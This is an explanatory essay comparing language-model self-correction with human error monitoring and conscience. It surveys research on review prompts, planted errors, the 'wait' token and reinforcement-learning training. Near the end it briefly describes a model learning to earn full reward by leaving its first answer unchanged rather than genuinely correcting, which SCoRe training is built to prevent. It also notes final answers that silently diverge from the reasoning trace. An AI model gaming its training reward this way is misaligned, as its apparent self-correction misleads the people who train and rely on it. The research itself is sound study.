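# Intrinsic self-correction in language models compared with human error monitoring and conscience

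## Self-correction, error monitoring and conscience: what is being compared

In intrinsic self-correction, a language model revises its own answer using only its own knowledge. People do something that looks similar when they detect their own errors and adjust to them, often before any outside signal arrives. Psychologists call this error monitoring. People also have a conscience, by which they judge their own conduct. In all three cases a system finds fault with something it has just done, which raises the question of whether catching mistakes of fact or reasoning is in any sense a precursor of judging oneself morally.

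In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model of the DeepSeek-R1 family a word problem in which each gallon of lemonade takes $3 of lemons and $2 of sugar. They planted a false total of $6 at the start of the model's working. The model continued from that figure and concluded that the sellers had spent $18.75 on lemons. After the word "Wait", with no outside signal that the sum was wrong, the model rechecked the costs, added 3 and 2 to get 5, and changed its answer to $15.

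The human counterpart is a typist who notices their own errors. In *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing*, Dahm and Rieger (2019) asked practised ten-finger typists to copy a text quickly, stop whenever they noticed an error, and say how they had noticed it. In some runs, cardboard hid the screen. The typists then reported about half as many errors, and one way they said they noticed errors was by feeling a finger make the wrong keystroke.

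As an example of conscience, suppose a woman falsely tells a friend she is ill so that she won't have to help him move house. He believes her and carries the boxes alone. That evening she is ashamed of the lie. The next day she tells him the truth and offers to help him unpack.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic correction

The term "intrinsic self-correction" comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and refers to a model trying to improve its first answer without outside feedback. Correction is extrinsic when the model has outside help, such as an error message from a program that runs its code, a search engine, a human comment, a second model's critique, or a label that gives the right answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two should be kept apart because a gain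 that depends on outside feedback does not show that the model could have recognised the mistake alone.

Labels, meaning the known correct answers, are the easiest kind of help to overlook. In some early experiments, the model never saw the correct answer, but the researchers used it to decide when to stop asking for revisions, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 this way on grade-school arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the labels, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review.

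The wording of the request can also help the model. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore add the condition that the model must have the same information for its first answer as for its revision, and that the first answer must be the best it can produce. Huang and colleagues had found a case that fails this test. In a constrained writing task, self-correction appeared to raise the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt contained clearer instructions than the original prompt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

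Extrinsic set-ups are still useful. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes a test in which small language models receive the correct answer and must find the flaw in their own earlier reasoning. A model that fails this test is unlikely to find the flaw without the answer.

Research on people includes a similar distinction. In *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex*, van Noordt and Segalowitz (2012) distinguish two dips in the scalp EEG. The error-related negativity (ERN) peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response and reflects internal monitoring, while the other dip follows negative feedback from outside. A wave that follows the ERN, the error positivity (Pe), is linked to awareness of the error.

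### How a model writes, and how it revises

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. This process never deletes a token, so a model that has written a wrong sum can only write more, and everything it writes afterwards depends on the mistake as well as on the question.

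Reasoning models are language models that have learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out long working before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, sits between special opening and closing markers, and the final answer comes after the closing one. Reflection is the part of a trace that re-examines an answer or step already reached. It may confirm the earlier result, or it may lead the model to abandon a step for a new one, which researchers call backtracking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists words that often signal backtracking, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm".

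A model's reasoning trace doesn't reliably show whether it has corrected an error, because the trace and the final answer can disagree. Phan and colleagues planted 3 + 4 = 6 in the working for a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. The model didn't question the sum in its trace, which ended at $20 a day. In its final answer, it added 3 and 4 to get 7 and gave the correct $18 without mentioning the change.

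Reinforcement learning changes which continuations are likely. In the common version, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer the trainers know, a program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the text in the attempts with correct answers. An attempt that contains a mistake and its correction earns the same reward as one without mistakes. The text people write to train models to follow instructions rarely includes mistakes and corrections. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted markers such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in several training sets. The median example contained none in five ordinary instruction sets, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections of text from reasoning models.

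The known answers used in such training are outside information, which makes reasoning models hard to classify under the definition. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) puts methods that rely on special fine-tuning in a separate category from intrinsic and external correction. But if a reasoning model receives no outside information while it answers, its revisions count as intrinsic for a comparison with people, because the typist also learned from outside feedback, through years of looking at the screen.

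### Six steps, from detection to amends

"Self-correction" covers several operations, and a system may be able to do one but not another. The table separates these operations into six steps and shows where each of the three opening cases fits.

| Step | What it involves | The lemonade sum | The typist | The lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registering that something is wrong | Yes | Yes | No slip to detect |
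| Location | Finding the faulty part | Yes: $3 + $2 | Yes: the wrong key | Does not arise |
| Repair | Putting something correct in its place | Yes: $15 | Not required by the task | Does not arise |
| Ownership | Treating the fault as one's own doing | Doubtful: researchers planted it | Yes | Yes |
| Moral judgement | Finding the act wrong by a moral standard | No | No | Yes |
| Amends | Acting to put things right with whoever was wronged | No | No | Yes: confession and help |

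Detection, location and repair concern correctness. Ownership, moral judgement and amends concern the agent's relation to what it did.

There is good evidence that a model can do well at one of the steps concerned with correctness and badly at another. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of that year struggled to locate logical mistakes but did markedly better once the researchers told them where the mistake was. How well models locate errors depends partly on how their reasoning is laid out. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that models located their errors more reliably when they wrote their reasoning as separate, complete steps than when they wrote it as continuous prose.

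A model can correct an error without detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) showed Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older Anthropic model, 148 of its own wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. It called only 15 of them wrong when asked whether each was correct, but fixed 43 when asked to check and correct them. Most likely, a model told to check its work often just solves the problem again, and sometimes gets the right answer whether or not it detected the original error. A rise in accuracy after review is therefore weak evidence of error detection.

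People can also correct an error without acknowledging that they made it. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) had typists write single words to dictation and then say whether they had made an error. The typists were told that a corrected error still counted. In the larger of two studies, they used the backspace key on 3,817 of the trials that contained an error, and on 394 of these they said they had made none. Conversely, in experiments by Logan and Crump described in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, typists who had typed correctly accepted blame for errors that the computer had inserted on the screen, although their typing slowed only after real errors.

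Ownership is harder to establish in a language model. Tsui placed the same false statement, that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. One model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own turn. On a range of harder problems, 14 open-source models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less successful at correcting an error in their own turn than the identical error in the user's. But Tsui had inserted the error in both cases, and claims only an effect of conversational role, not authorship. That models respond differently to text marked as their own does not establish that they treat an act as their own.

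### Epistemic errors and moral wrongs

An epistemic error is a false belief or a bad inference. A moral wrong is a breach of what one owes to others, or perhaps to oneself. Each can occur without the other. If the treasurer of a chess club adds up the subscriptions with reasonable care but slips in one column and reports £40 too little, the treasurer has made an epistemic error and wronged nobody. A treasurer who steals from the club for years, using forged receipts and accounts that balance, wrongs the club even if every sum is right and every inference about what the auditor will check is sound. Being better at catching mistakes would only have helped this treasurer conceal the theft.

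The two also overlap. A nurse who miscalculates a dose because he could not be bothered to check has made an arithmetical error, and he is to blame for it because he was careless, given what was at stake for the patient. If he had taken proper care and still reached the same wrong number, correction and perhaps regret would be appropriate, but guilt would not.

This is why the table leaves the lie blank at detection, location and repair. Dahm and Rieger explain the typist's case with a standard model of motor control, in which the brain compares the effect a person intended, the effect it predicts from the command to the muscles, and the effect the person observes. A mismatch is the error signal. The woman who said she was ill produced no such mismatch, because she intended her friend to believe her and he did. If her conscience involved a comparison, it was between what she had done and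 a standard she accepts, such as not deceiving one's friends. One could call that the same operation applied to a different standard, or one could think that caring about the standard is all that matters and the comparison is trivial. Much of the disagreement over precursors depends on which of these views is right.

Conscience here means the capacity to judge one's own conduct by moral standards one accepts, and to be moved by that judgement. Philosophers have offered richer accounts, and this working definition is neutral among them. It requires both the judgement and the motive, so a man who could list his wrongs accurately but felt no pull to do anything about them would not meet it. The definition also excludes much of what machine-learning papers call moral self-correction, in which a model revises biased, toxic or unethical output when told to reconsider. Although the output has moral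 content, the model may reword a toxic sentence much as it corrects a sum, without judging its own conduct by moral standards it accepts.

### Measures of error detection

Signal-detection theory separates a judge's sensitivity from their criterion, which a plain percentage mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the judge tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, is how far the judge leans towards one verdict. If H is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and F is the share of right answers flagged by mistake, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who flags 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A judge who flags 50% and 2% has almost the same d′ but a c of about 1, which means they are much more reluctant to flag answers as wrong.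 One of Pinet and Nozari's typists never reported an error at all, which gave a d′ of 0 and a c of 2.82.

The sign of c depends on which verdict counts as "yes". Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ask a model whether its answer is correct, so a bias towards judging answers correct appears as a negative c in their results.

AUROC applies when the judge gives a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if a model outputs a doubt score for each answer, and the wrong answer scores higher in 80% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

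Researchers can look inside the model with two further tools. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token it processes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a weighted sum of these numbers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) recorded a small Google model's activations at the equals sign of three-digit additions, just before it answered. Most of their classifiers, some linear and some not, correctly predicted more than 90% of the time whether the first digit of the answer would be right, compared with 50% for guessing.

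A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test this with activation patching, a researcher runs the model twice, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour changes. For example, the model might check 3 + 4 = 7 in the first run and 3 + 4 = 6 in the second. If copying activations from the second run into the first makes the model reject the correct sum, those activations help cause the verdict.

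## Experiments that ask a model to check its own answer

In the usual test of intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. The model writes a revised answer, either straight away or after writing a critique. The researchers score both answers against the correct one, which they don't show the model.

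Each question ends in one of four ways. The model is right both times, wrong both times, wrong and then right, or right and then wrong. Only the last two outcomes affect accuracy, which gives a simple identity:

change in accuracy = share of answers that went from wrong to right − share that went from right to wrong

Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes for most of their tests. One of these was logical satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", for example, holds if A and C are both true. Mistral Large solved 34.6% of these problems at first and 65.0% after review, having changed 32.5% of its answers from wrong to right and only 2.1% from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku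 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. These changes affected more than a quarter of its answers but nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%.

These shares depend partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, therefore also calculates two rates. The recovery rate, R, is the proportion of wrong answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate, H, is the proportion of right answers that it spoils. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, then:

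change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Two of Zhang's results show how much initial accuracy, A, matters. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 19.1%, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, Llama 3.1 70B had the same recovery rate and a much lower harm rate, 5.4%, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 8B model started with 17% of its answers right and the 70B model with 89%, so revision could spoil a much larger share of the 70B model's answers. Revision raises accuracy only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A). For a model that is right 90% of the time, the recovery rate must be more than nine times the harm rate.

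The small model's starting score is suspiciously low, because GPT-3.5, an older model, got about three-quarters of the same arithmetic problems right when Huang and colleagues tested it. Much of the 25.5-point gain may therefore come from making up for a poor first attempt. Across 29 models with openly available weights, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on the arithmetic and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

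### Early optimism and its critics

Much of the early enthusiasm for self-correction came from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model wrote a draft, commented on it and used the comments to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Worked examples in the prompts guided each step. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks.

The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. In dialogue writing, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but these are shares of one head-to-head comparison in which drafts of equal quality would have scored 50 each, so the gain is smaller than it looks. In mathematics, GPT-4 and ChatGPT gained only 0.2 points each, and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its own mathematics answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong, so at least three-quarters of the wrong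 answers must have received that comment. When Madaan and colleagues let an outside source tell the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

Huang and colleagues then showed how much of the reported success in reasoning depended on such outside signals. Stopping as soon as an answer matches the known correct one, or oracle label, protects right answers from revision and makes every request for another attempt a signal that the last answer was wrong. Under this rule, a program that guessed on five-option multiple-choice questions and never repeated an answer would score 20% at first, 40% after one revision and 60% after two, without any ability to judge its answers.

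On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the labels but fell to 38.1% after one round of review without them. The wrong options in this test often sound relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, but less sharply. On a sample of the arithmetic problems, it dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

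Asking a model to review its answer also uses extra computation, which can raise accuracy by itself. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is used. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the arithmetic problems with a single answer, 82.5% with a vote among three answers and 88.2% with a vote among nine. A debate between three copies of the model, which also used nine responses, reached only 83.0%. A self-correction method that calls the model three times should therefore at least beat a vote among three answers, but many studies did not make that comparison.

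Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found that some of its best-known papers used the correct answers as feedback or as a signal to stop, while others gave the model a weak first prompt. In Self-Refine, for example, some of the worked examples for first drafts didn't fit the task, but those for revisions did. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, in a fair comparison, a model correcting itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. They thought the hard part was producing the feedback, since models could usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback on what was wrong.

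They also named exceptions. A model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately, and each check is easier than writing the list. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic, and anyone can check a proposed solution by calculating the result.

### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav and colleagues followed this idea in choosing six benchmarks where a second look might help. SAT solutions are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, require long reasoning. Three word games, Wordle, Hangman and Codenames, allow many reasonable moves, so a review can serve as a second opinion. The five models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model whose version varied by benchmark. For BBEH and HLE, the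 models wrote a separate critique before revising.

Review produced a statistically significant improvement on every benchmark when the models were pooled. The clearest gains were on SAT, where review removed an average of 66% of the original errors and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. The other results were more mixed. The table gives the two cases described earlier and two from HLE, with recovery and harm rates calculated from the outcomes Stav and colleagues report.

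| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after review | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

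DeepSeek's gain on HLE was significant, but the model changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because so few of its initial answers were correct. A gain like this is poor evidence that a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

To find out what makes a task suitable for review, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate the 23 sub-tasks of BBEH on how easy the answers were to verify and how much reasoning they required. The average gain from review correlated with verifiability (0.65) and reasoning (0.54). Review raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, which were rated high on reasoning, and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendation, which was rated low on both. There were exceptions, such as a task on geometric shapes that requires a lot of reasoning, where scores fell by 2.1 points. The correlations were weaker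 for individual models, and only about half were significant.

In the game Codenames, where no answer is clearly wrong, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of its reviews, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues call this over-revision. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved, so frequent revision isn't harmful in itself. The best player, Gemini 3 Pro, changed 38.4% of its clues and improved the most.

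Elsewhere the Gemini Pro models gained less than most of the others. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model has less room to improve, or has already corrected itself while working out its first answer. Lack of room explains the SAT result, where Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. It can't explain the HLE result, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got about two-thirds of the questions wrong and still gained only 1.2 points. Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. In Li's experiments, two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. A model that rarely slips in simple arithmetic mostly errs by misunderstanding the problem, and it is likely to misunderstand it again when it reviews its answer.

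These comparisons are only partly fair by Kamoi and colleagues' standard. Stav and colleagues checked that the review prompts contained no new facts about the task, but the SAT review prompt asked for a clause-by-clause check and the first prompt didn't. On the open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt asked for an exact short answer, while the later ones asked for a critique and a new solution. Some of the gain may come from better instructions and longer reasoning. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare review with a vote among several answers.

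Self-correction can fail even when a task is easy to verify. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied Self-Refine's method to the Game of 24, one of the tasks on which Kamoi and colleagues expected self-correction to work. GPT-4o improved from 17% to 34%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 85% to 52% because it corrected 5% of its answers but changed 38% from right to wrong. Simple arithmetic would have shown that those 38% were right, so the model either didn't carry out the check or didn't act on the result.

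Wan and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to outline the problem's variables, constraints and general form before trying again, instead of asking it to criticise its answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 39% to 88%, and only 2% of its answers changed from right to wrong. The first attempt had no such outline, so the improvement may have come from the outline rather than from the model recognising its errors.

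### The same error in a different place

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Tsui separates these possibilities by comparing errors in the model's own turn with identical errors in the user's message. To place an error in the model's turn, Tsui writes the beginning of its reply, including the error, and lets the model continue. The errors include wrong answers to trivial questions, faulty steps inserted into school arithmetic, and real mistakes from other models' solutions.

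Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here means the proportion of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. If it does so in 36.3% of cases when the error is in its own turn and 55.6% when the error is in the user's message, the blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Models without reasoning training have an average blind spot of 64.5%.

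Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. The effect was very large for some models, such as Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a long reasoning trace. Without the trace, it recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with the trace. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

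Tsui attributes the blind spot to the scarcity of mistakes and corrections in ordinary training text, and tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a collection of reasoning traces. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably picked up a habit of correcting rather than new mathematical knowledge. Reasoning traces also differ from ordinary training text in other ways, such as working through a problem at length, so the experiment doesn't prove that the corrections alone caused the improvement.

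Qwen3 complicates the explanation. It uses the same weights with or without a reasoning trace, and its training included plenty of traces, yet the blind spot persists when it runs without one. Training on corrections is apparently not enough, and the model corrects itself in the format in which it learned to do so.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, give more importance to the labels that mark who is speaking. They placed a wrong claim in a model's own working and asked it to check its reasoning. In other runs they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the arithmetic errors when they were only in its own working, but did so in 86.7% of cases when they also appeared as memory entries. Repetition alone doesn't explain such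 effects, because repeating the claim inside the model's own working hardly raised the rate of rejection.

The main change was in whether the model named the error. Final answers improved little, because models had often already worked out the right answer and dropped the wrong figure without saying so. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to treat their own working as something to discuss and reject. They also trace this to training, which gives models far more practice in responding to other people's text than to their own, so the two explanations are compatible. Their samples were small, usually 30 problems, and they selected problems on which the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted, so the results can't show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

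Both experiments use planted errors, which matters for a comparison with people. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and showed these to the models as if they came from someone else. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of everyday mistakes that a model could correct if it tried.

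### A fresh session and a known answer

If a model judges its own work poorly because the work is marked as its own, or because the earlier conversation biases it, it should do better when it reviews the work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and scripts for talks, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under several conditions. The scores are F1 values, which combine the proportion of planted errors found with the proportion of reported errors that were real.

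A review in a fresh session, with no record of how the work was produced, scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh one, and a larger share of what it reported was wrong than in a single review. Song claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the fresh session also beat a single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs and that the records of another run were unreliable.

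The near-tie suggests that, once someone asks for a review, the model's history with the work matters less than the blind spot might suggest. The study can't settle the matter because it used only one model, and the fresh reviews were in English while the original-session reviews were in Korean, which may have affected both the reviews and their scoring. Unlike most of the other studies, it measured detection directly, and even in the best condition the model found only about 27% of the planted errors.

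*More Yap Less Meaning* gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) the correct answer and asked them to find the flaw in their own. Each model wrote itself a hint that couldn't give the answer away, then tried the question again with the hint. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so they couldn't change any right answers to wrong ones. Even so, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, and models with reasoning training gained no more than the others.

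The models may still have found the flaw, because writing a good hint is a separate skill. A model might detect that it had added where it should have multiplied, but explain this badly. Many of the hints were vague or illogical. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, often because the model had begun to repeat itself or invent a continuation of the problem. The result applies to small models and is little guide to how much the strongest models of late 2026 could do with the same help.

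### What the request gives away

All experiments that ask a model to review its answer are limited by the fact that the request itself hints at a mistake. People seldom ask someone to find the problems in an answer unless they suspect there are some, so a model trained on human text will probably take the request as a sign that something is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the wording of the request made a large difference to Llama 2, which initially solved 62.0% of a sample of arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell to 58.0% when they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, and to 43.5% when they asked it to assume that the answer could be right or wrong and report any serious problems.

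Zhang tested five versions of the instruction on 11 models, starting each time from the same first answers to the yes-or-no questions. Some versions encouraged the models to keep their answers, others to change them, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to change produced more harmful changes than helpful ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in criterion, with the models becoming readier to call an answer wrong, rather than an improvement in sensitivity. For example, a model that reversed every yes-or-no answer would have recovery and harm rates of 100% without detecting any errors.

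Counting all four outcomes guards against part of this problem, because a model that merely follows the hint will also change right answers to wrong ones. On SAT, Mistral Large corrected half its wrong answers and lost few right ones, which is good evidence that a model can repair its errors selectively when asked, but no evidence that it would have detected them unasked. The same limit applies to the recoveries after "Wait", because Tsui supplied the word, and in ordinary text it often comes just before a change of mind.

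People's error monitoring usually works without such a cue. Dahm and Rieger's typists were told beforehand to stop when they noticed an error, but nobody interrupted them to ask whether a particular word was right. The closest equivalent here is Tsui's test without "Wait", in which the model continues from an error in its own turn. Most of the ordinary models continued without correcting the error. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and their traces often contain unprompted reversals.

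## What happens when a reasoning model writes "wait"

The best-known unprompted reversal comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). DeepSeek took a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the rewards depended on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Partway through training, the model interrupted its work on a mathematics problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began to re-evaluate its steps.

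DeepSeek called this reconsidering an example of "how reinforcement learning can lead to unexpected and sophisticated outcomes", in a comment reprinted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Nobody had rewarded the model specifically for reconsidering. If rewards for correct answers were enough to produce the habit, something like error monitoring could develop without being taught directly. Critics soon questioned whether the training had produced the habit, and later studies examined how often it leads to a correction.

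### Where the habit comes from

Liu, Chen and colleagues replied in a blog post in February 2025. They gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from several families and found that all except the Llama models wrote phrases suggesting self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. Many of these reflections were superficial and didn't lead to a correct answer. They left "wait" out of their list of phrases because it doesn't always signal reflection. A follow-up, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), tested the base model DeepSeek used to make R1-Zero and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections weren't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

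*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the US company Essential AI, examined an even earlier stage, when models are still learning to predict ordinary text. The researchers took 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open OLMo-2 models. They gave each checkpoint six sets of problems with working that contained a planted error, added "Wait," and let the model continue. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. When the working was the model's own failed attempt, it recovered at least once in 154 of 240 combinations. One recovery per problem set is an easy standard to meet, but accuracy on the planted errors also rose with more training.

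On one set of arithmetic problems, the researchers compared "Wait," with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". If e is the share of cases in which the model went on to acknowledge an error after "Wait,", then its accuracy was close to:

e × (accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (rate of silent recovery with nothing added)

When "Wait," led the model to acknowledge an error, the model did about as well as if it had been told in the prompt that there was one; otherwise, the word made little difference.

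However, all the working in these tests was wrong, so a model that always reported a mistake would always have been right. Later checkpoints acknowledged errors in their own failed attempts more often, but they may simply have become more likely to report errors in general, rather than better at detecting them. Their accuracy on those attempts improved much less consistently.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the prompt format had held down its starting score. It wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million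 tokens. By contrast, when base models without the word were trained on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 adopted it.

In OLMo-3, the successor to the models Essential AI tested, "wait" was almost absent after the main phase of pre-training. It appeared about 4 times per thousand tokens after a later phase whose data included reasoning traces, and about 13 times after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's "aha moment" probably arose in a similar way, with the base model picking up the habit of writing "wait" from text and reinforcement learning making it more common.

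### How rewards can favour reconsideration

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and rechecks its work in four. Three of those four are correct, but only one of the other four is. GRPO then strengthens three attempts with a recheck and one without, so rechecking becomes more common. This requires a base model that already rechecks sometimes, because GRPO can only strengthen behavior that appears in the attempts.

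This process rewards rechecking whenever it corrects more answers than it spoils, and that doesn't require good error detection. On hard problems most first answers are wrong, so even a model that rechecks indiscriminately can earn more reward.

More selective rechecking would save effort. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyzes mathematically when searching within a trace is efficient. One of its results assumes that reflection points to a wrong step within a limited distance of where the mistake occurred. To meet this assumption, a model must locate the mistake as well as detect it, and the word "wait" alone doesn't identify a step.

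Before R1-Zero appeared, Google DeepMind researchers had tried to train self-correction directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems and then review its answers. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because it changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

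Training the model on examples of successful corrections didn't solve the problem. When the examples were its own successful revisions, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones, 19.6%. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed right, it made far fewer of these changes but also corrected fewer wrong answers, and review raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. In another version of the training, review changed no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples, which differed from the ones it made after training, and it learned to write a good first answer and leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning also allows the second behavior, because a good first answer earns the full reward if the model leaves it unchanged.

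The SCoRe method trains the model in two stages to keep it from earning the reward just by improving its first answer. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

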